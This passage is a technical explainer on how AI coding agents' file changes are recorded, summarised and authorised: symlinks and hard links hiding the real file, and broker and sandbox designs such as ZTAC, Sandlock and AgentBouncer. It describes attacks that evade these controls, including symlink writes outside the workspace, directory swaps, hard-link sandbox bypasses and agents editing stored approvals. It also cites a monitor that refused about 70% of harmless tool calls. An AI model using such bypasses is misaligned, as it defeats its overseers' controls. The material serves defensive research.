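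eBPF is a way to load small programs into the Linux kernel and run them at chosen points. At the start of a system call, such a program can read the requested path from the memory of the process. The kernel hasn't looked the path up yet, so there is no inode to record. Another thread can also change the text after the recorder has read it and before the kernel does. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, describe a sandbox for agents' commands that leaves path names out of its live events for this reason, although it intercepts calls with a different kernel feature.

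An eBPF program can instead run at a security hook, where the kernel has found the file and is about to allow or refuse an operation on it. There the program can read the file's device and inode numbers, link count and mount, and build the resolved path, but the requested path is no longer available. A recorder that uses both points and matches the events by thread can fill all five columns of the table, although the requested path is uncertain if threads share memory. Loading programs at security hooks generally requires administrator rights, so this method suits agents on company-managed machines better than agents that developers install themselves.

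Apple's Endpoint Security interface gives security products on a Mac much the same view as a security hook. For each file in an event, it provides the path and the data returned by stat, including the device, inode and link count. A write through notes.txt would appear under the path of config/settings.ini. The interface also reports new hard links, renames and mounts as separate events, and its file-close event shows whether the process modified the file. Apple must approve each developer who uses the interface, and the program must run with administrator rights.

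### Snapshots and overlays

A program can find changes by comparing snapshots, without having to catch each operation. Before the session, it goes through the chosen directories without following symbolic links and saves every path with its type, link text, device and inode numbers, link count and hash. The hash is a short value calculated from the file's contents, and any edit changes it. After the session, the program takes a second snapshot and compares the two. In Ana's project it would find a new hash for config/settings.ini and an unchanged link at notes.txt. If the snapshots included /home/ana/shared, defaults.ini would also appear as changed, with the same inode number as config/settings.ini, and the program could report the two names together.

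Comparing snapshots covers ignored files and the .git directory, which git diff leaves out. But snapshots don't record which process made each change, the order of the changes, or the name through which a file was changed. They also miss changes that the agent later reversed and changes to files outside the chosen directories. Comparing only sizes and modification times is much faster than hashing, but a program can set a file's modification time to any value.

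An overlay file system collects changes as they happen in a writable upper layer above a read-only lower layer, and shows the agent both as one normal directory tree. When a program opens a file in the lower layer for writing, the kernel copies it to the upper layer, and the program changes the copy. After update.py runs, the upper layer contains config/settings.ini but not notes.txt, so the target appears under its own path. Ana can review this layer before applying any changes to the real project.

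The list can include files whose contents never changed, because opening a file for writing is enough to copy it into the upper layer. The copy can have a different inode number, and copying a hard-linked file separates it from its other names unless the administrator has turned on an extra option. A write to a volume mounted from elsewhere goes straight to that volume and leaves nothing in the upper layer.

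Copying the changes back needs the same precautions as any other write, because somebody may have replaced a directory in the real project with a symlink since Ana approved the list.

Sandlock captures writes this way without administrator rights or a special mount. A supervising process intercepts the calls that open, delete and rename files, and sends the changes to a separate directory. The user can preview the changes, then commit or discard them. Wang and Zheng measured about 5 milliseconds of extra startup time and no loss of speed with Redis, but Redis is a database that mostly tests network and memory performance, so a build that writes thousands of files would be a harder test. The sandbox passed all ten of their enforcement checks, which covered permissions, network access and resource limits, but not how the preview treats links.

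### How a summary loses the file's identity

Companies often send logs from many machines to one product, which converts them to a common set of fields. According to LogRhythm's *Vendor Documentation*, its product puts the name from a Linux PATH record in a field meant for a parent process's path and lists the inode and device numbers as "N/A". For Ana's event, the converted record would contain notes.txt and nothing that leads to settings.ini, even though the kernel had recorded the right inode number.

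Simple clean-up rules can have the same effect. In 2010 a user asked which of two PATH records mattered, and Grubb, in *the PATH record*, advised throwing away the one that had an inode number but no name. That was sensible for a person who wanted a readable path, but in a program that builds change reports, the same rule could delete the only record of a file that had lost its name. Schaufler pointed out that a file can stay open and generate events after someone removes all its names.

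Some programs rebuild full paths after a write by joining the working directory to the name and calling realpath. Grubb described this as the usual method for older system calls. If a link has changed since the write, the result is wrong, so the recorder should resolve the path when the write happens and save it.

Merging by name causes a different error. Suppose notes.txt is a symbolic link. The agent writes through it, then saves a new version of notes.txt by rename, which replaces the link with an ordinary file, and then edits that file. A program that groups records by name finds three changes to notes.txt and prints "updated notes.txt", although two files changed and the project lost a link. The kernel's audit code once had a related fault. It matched records by comparing the text of names, until a fix by Moore made it use the inode number where there was a valid one.

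Grouping by inode alone is also unreliable, because a program that saves by rename gives the file a new inode number each time, so ten saves of settings.ini would look like ten files. Reused inode numbers make two unrelated files look like one. Research on provenance, the history of how data came to be, has dealt with both problems. PASS, a storage system built at Harvard in the 2000s, gave each file an additional number that it never reused. CamFlow, a later recorder that uses Linux's security hooks, stores the path separately and connects it to the file object, so one object can have several names over time. A change report can likewise keep the names and the object in separate fields and use a record of each rename to connect them.

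Filters that shorten logs also need to track renames. LogGC, a research tool, shrinks audit logs by removing events about temporary files that no longer affect anything. A cruder filter might hide every event on a file whose name ends in .tmp. When a program saves by writing the new text to such a file and then renaming it over the original, that filter would remove the write from the log and leave only the rename.

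Some storage systems avoid the symlink problem by recording the path of the target. According to NetApp's *Considerations when auditing symlinks and hard links*, its ONTAP software does this whenever a client uses a link. This works well for symlinks, although the requested path is lost. NetApp describes the same treatment for hard links, which it presents as pointing to an original file. But hard links to a file are all equal, so the software has to choose one of the names, and a reader who knows the file by another may not recognise it.

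A language model can add a further error when it writes the summary. If it receives only "notes.txt", it can't tell that the settings changed, and it could easily write that the agent updated the meeting notes. The transcript of the agent's commands doesn't help with changes made inside a program. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) tested defences for coding agents, including three that used a model to judge only the prompt or the tool calls. Two of these missed most harmful operations hidden in tools and scripts, and the third stopped most of them but also refused about 70% of harmless tool calls. The paper's own system, which examines system calls, was still unreliable when a write's safety depended on the new text, because its model received the path but not the contents.

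### The notes.txt write from record to sentence

The table follows Ana's event through three stages. The middle column shows each program keeping only the names, and the right-hand column shows each keeping the object as well.

| Stage | Names only | With object identity |
|---|---|---|
| Raw record | notes.txt, working directory /home/ana/project | The same, plus device 66, inode 5077 |
| Normalised record | Write to /home/ana/project/notes.txt | Requested notes.txt; resolved /home/ana/project/config/settings.ini; device 66, inode 5077 |
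| Summary | Updated notes.txt | Changed config/settings.ini through the link notes.txt |

Every step in the middle column looks correct. The normalising program joined the directory and the name properly, and the summary repeats the result. The mistake is assuming that the joined path names the file that changed. Checking the summary against the normalised record would not reveal this mistake, because the two agree.

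The resolved path in the right-hand column has to come from outside the audit record. The recorder can get it at a security hook, or a program can search a snapshot for inode 5077. If the search finds two names, the report should give both. If it finds none, the report can still give the numbers, which somebody may be able to match with a backup or an earlier log.

### One report entry

An entry with the following fields would let a reader check the summary without going back to the raw logs. In this example, the file's second hard link is at /home/ana/shared/defaults.ini. The process details, mount number and hashes are invented.

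```
Operation:        write in place
Requested path:   notes.txt (from /home/ana/project)
Resolved path:    /home/ana/project/config/settings.ini
Object:           device 66, inode 5077
Links followed:   notes.txt -> "config/settings.ini"
Link count:       2
Mount:            31, attached at /home
Contents before:  sha256 7b1e9c...
Contents after:   sha256 e04c52...
Process:          4182, started 14:02:11, "python update.py", tool call 17
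```

A change report should record the requested path together with its starting directory, because a relative path doesn't identify a file on its own. If the call starts from an open directory, the report should give that directory's path and inode number rather than the working directory.

The software should read the file's device and inode numbers, link count and mount from the open descriptor. When a program saves by rename, the entry should identify both the file the name pointed to before the save and the one it points to now. The old file's link count shows whether the save left another hard link pointing to it. If the program runs in a container, the entry should also give the file's path on the host.

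The entry should include the path stored in each symbolic link, because somebody may change or delete the link later. A reader can then still see why notes.txt led to settings.ini on that day. A chain of links needs one line for each link.

The two hashes show whether the contents changed and let Ana test whether the file is still in the state that the agent left. An editing tool has to calculate the first hash before it opens the file for writing, because many programs empty a file as they open it. For other programs, the recorder can use a snapshot from before the command, or a fanotify permission event, which holds the open call until the recorder responds. If a file contains a short password, even a hash can be risky, since somebody could try likely passwords until one matches. A hash made with a secret key avoids this.

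The system reuses process numbers too, so the entry includes the start time to identify the process. It's more useful to log the full command than the program's name, which may be just python3. The number of the tool call connects the write to what the agent was doing, but this connection can easily be wrong if the recorder runs behind. Joos and Pradel examined an earlier monitor, AgentSentinel, and found that 29 of its 36 false alarms came from judging an event against an outdated tool call.

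### The sentence a reader sees

Few people will read the whole entry, so its first sentence must be accurate and should begin with the file that changed, then mention the link. A reader who skims the list, or whose screen cuts off the end of the line, will then still see which file changed.

| What happened | What the summary should print |
|---|---|
| A write went through a link | Changed config/settings.ini through the link notes.txt |
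| The target is outside the workspace | Changed /home/ana/shared/reports/june.txt, OUTSIDE the project, through the link reports |
| The file has another hard link | Changed config/settings.ini, which has one other name |
| The agent made a link | Created a link from docs to /home/ana/shared/docs |
| A link has a new target | Changed the link notes.txt to lead to README.md instead of config/settings.ini |
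| A save replaced a link | Replaced the link notes.txt with an ordinary file; config/settings.ini did not change |
| A program opened a file but left its contents alone | Opened config/settings.ini for writing; same contents as before |
| The recorder found no name | Changed a file with no known name (device 66, inode 5102) |

A change report should list each new symbolic link, hard link or mount on its own line, even though creating one changes no existing file's contents. Every later write through it, possibly in another session, goes to its target, and that line may be the only warning.

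An ordinary program can fill in these sentences from the entry's fields. If a language model writes the summary, it can group related changes and explain why the agent made them, but it should copy the paths from the entries. The software can then check that each path in the text matches an entry and that the text includes every entry for a change outside the workspace.

A report should also state what the recorder covered, such as "Recorded changes in /home/ana/project from 14:02 to 14:09; 0 records lost". Linux audit counts lost records, as *auditctl(8)* describes, and a program can read the count before and after the session. Such a recording can support the statement "No changes recorded in the project", but it supports "No files changed" only if the sandbox made every other location read-only.

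### Noise, cost and blind spots

Even a short task produces far more events than a person can read. AgentBouncer made an average of 28,167 decisions about system calls per attack-free task, most of them about harmless reads. Fixed rules settled 96.69%, saved decisions settled nearly all the rest, and only 7.8 per task went to a language model. Joos and Pradel calculated that without the rules and saved decisions, the model's decisions would have cost about $13 and taken more than 25 hours per task.

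A change report can shorten its list in a similar way, first by leaving out files a program only read. The remaining changes from one command can share a line, such as "npm install created 31,402 files in node_modules". But the software should group them by resolved path, and some entries should always stay separate: writes outside the workspace, writes through a link, new or changed links, and in-place writes to files with more than one name. In a pnpm project, that last rule needs an exception for files the installation linked from the store.

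Relying on path names can also cause errors when decisions are saved and reused. In one of AgentBouncer's runs, the model approved reading a single file and extended the approval to the entire /sys directory, which later allowed a read that nobody had judged. Similarly, a report that treats everything below node_modules as routine would treat changes to Ana's shared files as routine if one of those directories were a link to them.

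The overhead of recording depends mostly on how much the recorder has to examine. The kernel evaluates each audit rule for every system call by every program, so *auditctl(8)* recommends combining rules and limiting them to particular files or directories where possible. Hashing a large project twice can take minutes, but a program can save time by hashing only the files that an event recorder or an overlay lists.

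Most developers can reasonably combine a full entry from the agent's own editing tool with an overlay or snapshot for shell commands, inside a sandbox that blocks writes elsewhere. This needs no kernel programming and usually leaves only the process and the requested path uncertain. An organisation that has to investigate incidents across many machines will also want events from security hooks.

Recorders still miss some changes. Neither inotify nor fanotify reports edits that a program makes to a file mapped into its memory, but a snapshot would find them. Linux programs can also submit file operations through io_uring, a queue they share with the kernel, and a recorder attached to ordinary system calls misses these operations. Linux audit has a separate list of rules for them. If the agent asks a background service to write a file, the record names the service's process, not the agent's.

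None of these records cover changes on other computers. Sandlock can discard an agent's file changes, but it can't take back a request that the agent has already sent over the network. A changed file can also cause damage after the session's recorder has stopped, as when an automated build runs a script that the agent changed hours before. Any process with administrator rights can switch off a local recorder or edit its log, unless a separate program that the process can't control signs and stores the entries.

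## Tying permission to the file itself

A recorder identifies the changed file only after the write. A permission system can identify it beforehand and grant access to the file object instead of a name. Commey built a prototype that does this, called Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC). It works out which object an operation will use, authorises it, and then uses only that object.

The agent runs in a cell, a sandbox where it can't directly open files in its workspace, start programs or use the network. To do any of these, it must send a request to the broker, a program outside the sandbox that decides whether to allow the operation and, if it does, carries it out. The design assumes that an attacker already controls the agent, so the broker ignores any reason the agent gives for a request.

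### A write request, step by step

Suppose Ana has added a rule that any write in config needs her approval, and the agent asks to replace the text of notes.txt, which is still a symlink to config/settings.ini. The broker handles the request in six steps:

1. **Authenticate.** The broker checks the cell's signature on the request. It rejects a request that is more than 30 seconds old or that repeats an earlier one.
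2. **Resolve.** It follows the link, arrives at config/settings.ini, and notes the file's device and inode numbers, 66 and 5077. If the resolved path were outside the workspace, it would stop here.
3. **Decide.** It compares the resolved path with its rules in order, and the first match determines whether to allow the request, deny it or ask a person. Ana's rule for config applies, even though the agent asked for notes.txt.
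4. **Gate.** It holds the request and shows Ana the resolved operation, a write to config/settings.ini, with a hash of the new text. Once she approves, the agent sends the request again with the approval's identifier.
5. **Execute.** It opens each directory from the last, checks that settings.ini is still inode 5077, writes the new text to a temporary file and renames that file over settings.ini.
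6. **Record.** It saved a signed record of the authorisation before it changed anything, and now adds a second record with the result.

The broker saves by rename, so the authorised object is the file that the write replaces, not the one that holds the new text. The check and the rename in step 5 are separate calls. Commey argues that no program the broker started can run between them, because the broker handles one request at a time and leaves none of those programs running.

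If the broker can't save the authorisation record, it doesn't carry out the operation. Each record contains a hash of the one before, so anyone who edits or removes a record breaks the chain, unless they remove only the newest records. Detecting that requires a later hash kept elsewhere. The signed receipt that the broker gives the agent for each request can serve this purpose. The records describe the resolved operation, but Commey's list of their fields doesn't include the device and inode numbers. A broker that also supplied change reports should add them, since it already has them from step 2.

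### What an approval covers

When the agent presents an approval, ZTAC resolves the request again in case a link has changed, and accepts the approval only if the cell, the tool, the parameters and the resolved object are unchanged. For a new file, the approval records that no file exists at that path. For a Git commit, the approval also covers the current commit, the branch and the index. Each approval can be used only once and expires after ten minutes.

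This strictness will sometimes cancel an approval for a harmless reason. If Ana saves settings.ini while the agent is waiting, and her editor replaces files by rename, the inode number changes and the broker has to ask for approval again. That seems reasonable, because the file she agreed to change is no longer there.

Tying permission only to the wording of a request is weaker than tying it to the file. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, tested a token that covers seven fields, including the agent, the session, the tool and its arguments. In replays of 118 Claude Code runs, the token stopped an approval from passing to a different agent or session, but it made no significant difference when the fields stayed the same and only the effect changed. When Commey kept ZTAC's exact request fields but removed the link to the object and the repository's state, two more attacks succeeded.

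*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system that marks a one-use approval as used before the first step that has any effect. If the program then crashes, the approval stays used, so the agent can't make the same change twice on one approval. Ana might have to approve a write again even though it never happened.

An approval to run a program needs to cover more than the program's own file. Ana might approve update.py, which might then read a settings file that somebody has changed since the approval. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) measured how often this could happen in 20 public repositories. Of 542 commits that changed a file the approved run would read, 296 left the approved file unchanged, and all of them were ordinary development.

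Hossen proposes binding the approval to every file the run is configured to read, which would mean asking for approval again after about one commit in ten. Listing those files is harder than hashing them. When Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to produce the lists, 59 of 62 covered every relevant file in the workspace, but two lists for a deployment contained none of its configuration files. The software should therefore take the list from the deployment tool or a manifest rather than from the agent.

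### The 74 attacks

Commey tested ZTAC with 74 scripted attacks in seven categories: the file system, running programs, files left for other tools to run later, the network, the request protocol, approvals, and actions the agent took directly without the broker. After each attack, a program checked for the attack's actual effect, such as a changed file or a marked secret in a server's log, without relying on the broker's own account.

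| Protection | Successful attacks, all 74 | Successful attacks, file system (15) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 15 |
| Tool allowlist | 66 | 11 |
| Allowlist and command sandbox | 56 | 7 |
| ZTAC's broker without the cell's sandbox | 12 | 0 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 0 |

The allowlist refused absolute paths and "..", and limited the agent to certain commands and hosts, but it didn't resolve links. The command sandbox also limited where programs could write, but it didn't cover the agent's own file tools, so both attacks that wrote outside the workspace through a symlink still succeeded. These two setups imitate the protections in common coding agents, but Commey didn't test the products themselves.

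Full ZTAC blocked 58 attacks and held 14 for review. In the file-system category it blocked 10 and held 5. Four of those five were attempts to read a protected file under its own name or another one. Nobody answered the held requests during the test, so their outcome depends on what a real reviewer would do, though the reviewer would at least see the protected file's real name. The two attacks that succeeded sent a secret to a permitted network address in a form that ZTAC's scanner didn't recognise, and tying permission to files can't prevent that.

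The broker alone did not stop an agent that could bypass it. Without the cell's sandbox, all 10 direct attacks succeeded, and one altered the stored approvals. A developer who adds object-bound approvals to an existing agent therefore also has to prevent the agent from accessing the approval store.

The 74 attacks include reconstructions of 10 publicly reported incidents, among them the writes through symlinks that Wiz found in six assistants. The allowlist alone let all 10 through, and the allowlist with a command sandbox let 6 through. ZTAC blocked 7 and held 3.

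Commey also removed defences one at a time to see which mattered. When the broker applied its rules to the requested name instead of the resolved file, five more attacks succeeded. Removing the approval step let 18 more through, which means much of ZTAC's result depends on asking a person at the right moment.

### Directory-swap trials

ZTAC has two defences against a swapped directory: the broker opens each directory from the last, and the programs it starts can't create further processes. Commey ran 10 trials of a directory swap with each combination:

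| Defences in place | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Both | 0 of 10 |
| Only opening each directory from the last | 0 of 10 |
| Only the ban on new processes | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 10 of 10 |

Each of these defences should work every time, so testing them takes fewer trials than measuring a defence that usually works, for which ten would be too few. However, all the trials involved reading. Writes depend on the two separate calls in step 5, and no trial tested a swap between them.

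### Cost in time and lost functions

ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations and needed 8 approval prompts. It couldn't start a subprocess, create a Python virtual environment or read protected settings from a Python program. It completed 4 of 7 longer workflows and failed on a virtual environment, a build that used a subprocess, and `git commit -a`. The allowlist completed everything, with or without the command sandbox.

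The ban on new processes is the most serious of these drawbacks. Opening each directory relative to the previous one stopped every swap even without the ban, but the argument that writes are safe also relies on the ban. If the ban were removed, the broker would need another way to make sure that no program keeps running after its request ends. Commey suggests that Linux control groups, which track all the processes a program starts, could do this.

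The delay is small. A request that did nothing took 4.0 milliseconds, of which about 3.6 went to authentication, mainly saving the request's identifier to disk to prevent replays. Writing a 4 KiB file took 7.1 milliseconds instead of 4.0, and a short Python run took 26.4 instead of 8.0. These times exclude the optional step of forcing each audit record to disk. A person would hardly notice the delay next to a language model's response time, but several agents that share a broker could wait much longer, because one long-running program blocks all other requests.

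### Path faults in ZTAC itself

While building the tests and reviewing the code, Commey found eight faults in ZTAC that the existing attacks had missed. Seven were cases in which the system checked a name and then acted on a different object. Six of those concerned files and paths:

| What ZTAC checked | What could differ later | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The file that an approval covered | The target, if a link changed after the approval | Bind the approval to the resolved object |
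| A resolved path | A directory earlier in that path | Open each directory from the last |
| Files below a protected directory name | A directory that received the protected name afterwards | Control creating and renaming the directory too |
| A new file's exact spelling | The file that other tools open under another letter case | Ignore case in the rules |
| A file name, treated as plain text | The same name, read as part of the sandbox's rules | Escape special characters |
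| A protected file's name, in the program sandbox | An existing hard link to that file | Refuse to run programs while such links exist |

The seventh concerned approvals for Git commits, which stayed valid after the staged files had changed. The eighth simply broke `git diff`.

Commey set out to remove this kind of fault but still introduced it seven times, in a system with about 3,200 lines of trusted code. Developers of larger agents who give links less thought have probably made similar mistakes. Commey also reports that extending the tests kept turning up new aliases, so other faults may remain.

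The hard-link fault shows how the gap returns. The broker already asked for approval before reading a file with several links. The sandbox for programs enforced the same rules but recognised files only by name, so a program could read a protected file through another link. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) gives the same warning about command sandboxes in general, because their rules describe paths and not files. It also recommends blocking the creation, renaming and removal of every denied path and its parents, which is close to ZTAC's repair for renamed directories. A test of one rule should therefore run through every part of the system that enforces it.

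### Limits of the prototype

The same author designed ZTAC, wrote the attacks and built the weaker setups for comparison, so the result of 2 in 74 is good evidence that the mechanisms work as intended but weak evidence of how ZTAC would perform against an attack the author hadn't thought of. The code and tests are public, so others can add tests. The evaluation used one small Python project and a scripted client, and no one has adapted an existing agent to work through the broker. The prototype also relies on a macOS sandbox interface that Apple has deprecated, although other agents use it too.

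Refusing hard links would disrupt everyday work. The broker won't start a program if one ordinary file in the workspace has a second link, so an agent couldn't run tests in a repository where Git has hard-linked its history files. A Linux version would have the same problem with many pnpm projects.

No Linux version exists. Landlock, a kernel feature that lets a program restrict itself without administrator rights, would be the natural basis for one. A rule starts from an open descriptor for a directory and grants rights to everything below it (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). The kernel applies the rule to the place where it finds the file, so a symlink from Ana's project to /home/ana/shared wouldn't make the shared directory writable. But a hard link or bind mount inside the project would still give access to a shared file.

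Landlock also can't make exceptions inside a permitted directory, so unlike ZTAC, it can't allow writes to the project while protecting .env inside it. Commey suggests giving programs a view of the workspace that omits the protected files, or adding a supervising process. *Airlock* (2026) instead passes every file request through a monitor, which sets the program's rights when it opens a file and keeps them for that open handle. Its rules still name paths, but renaming the file later doesn't change what the program may do with it.

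### Sandlock and AgentBouncer

Sandlock and AgentBouncer both run on Linux and control the programs an agent starts, but they identify files differently from ZTAC:

| | ZTAC | Sandlock | AgentBouncer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | The agent and the programs it starts | Commands the agent starts | System calls and network requests made by the agent's tools |
| How it identifies a file | Resolved path, device and inode | Position below a permitted directory | Path in the request |
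| What decides | Fixed rules, and a person for some requests | Fixed rules, and optional code in the agent's software | Fixed rules, then a language model |
| Main security test | 74 attacks: 2 succeeded, 14 held | 10 checks: all passed | 340 attacks: 36 succeeded |

Wang and Zheng divide Sandlock's work by when each decision is possible. Landlock enforces the directory rules, which are fixed before the command starts, and a supervising process handles whatever depends on what the command does, such as network destinations. The supervisor uses a kernel feature called seccomp user notification. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns that this feature is not intended for enforcing security policy. Sandlock leaves paths to Landlock and refuses any other operation it can't decide on without a race.

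Sandlock is easier to use than ZTAC. Wang and Zheng ran Python, make, Node and pytest unmodified once the tools had access to their temporary directories. But Sandlock trusts the agent's own software, so it offers no protection when that software itself writes through a link. The ten checks are evidence that the basic rules work, but none involved a link or a swapped directory. Landlock's documentation is therefore a better guide to what happens with links.

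AgentBouncer can allow an operation for one task and refuse it for another. If its fixed rules don't determine whether to allow a system call, a language model judges whether the call is safe and whether the task needs it. Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer by combining 85 harmful goals, most of them adapted from an existing collection, with four ways of introducing them and a set of real programming tasks. AgentBouncer reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 99.41% to 10.59%. The agent solved about as many tasks as before, and only 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed. Each task took 47 seconds longer and cost an extra $0.0036.

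These figures aren't directly comparable with ZTAC's, because the attacks were different and few of those in AgentBouncer's tests depended on a second name for a file. When Joos and Pradel used fixed rules alone, removing the model and denying everything the rules didn't cover, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks solved fell from 72.94% to 8.24%.

AgentBouncer ties permission less closely to the file itself. It uses the same notification feature as Sandlock but passes paths to the model, and Joos and Pradel don't describe how it resolves links or what happens if a path changes after the decision. It also saves decisions by path and reuses them for the rest of the session, assuming that the path still leads to the same file with the same contents. Saved decisions wrongly allowed 2 of the 340 attacks, including the read in /sys.

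Storing the device and inode numbers with each saved decision would catch a changed link or a replaced file. It wouldn't catch a script edited in place, so a decision to run a file should also include a hash of its contents.
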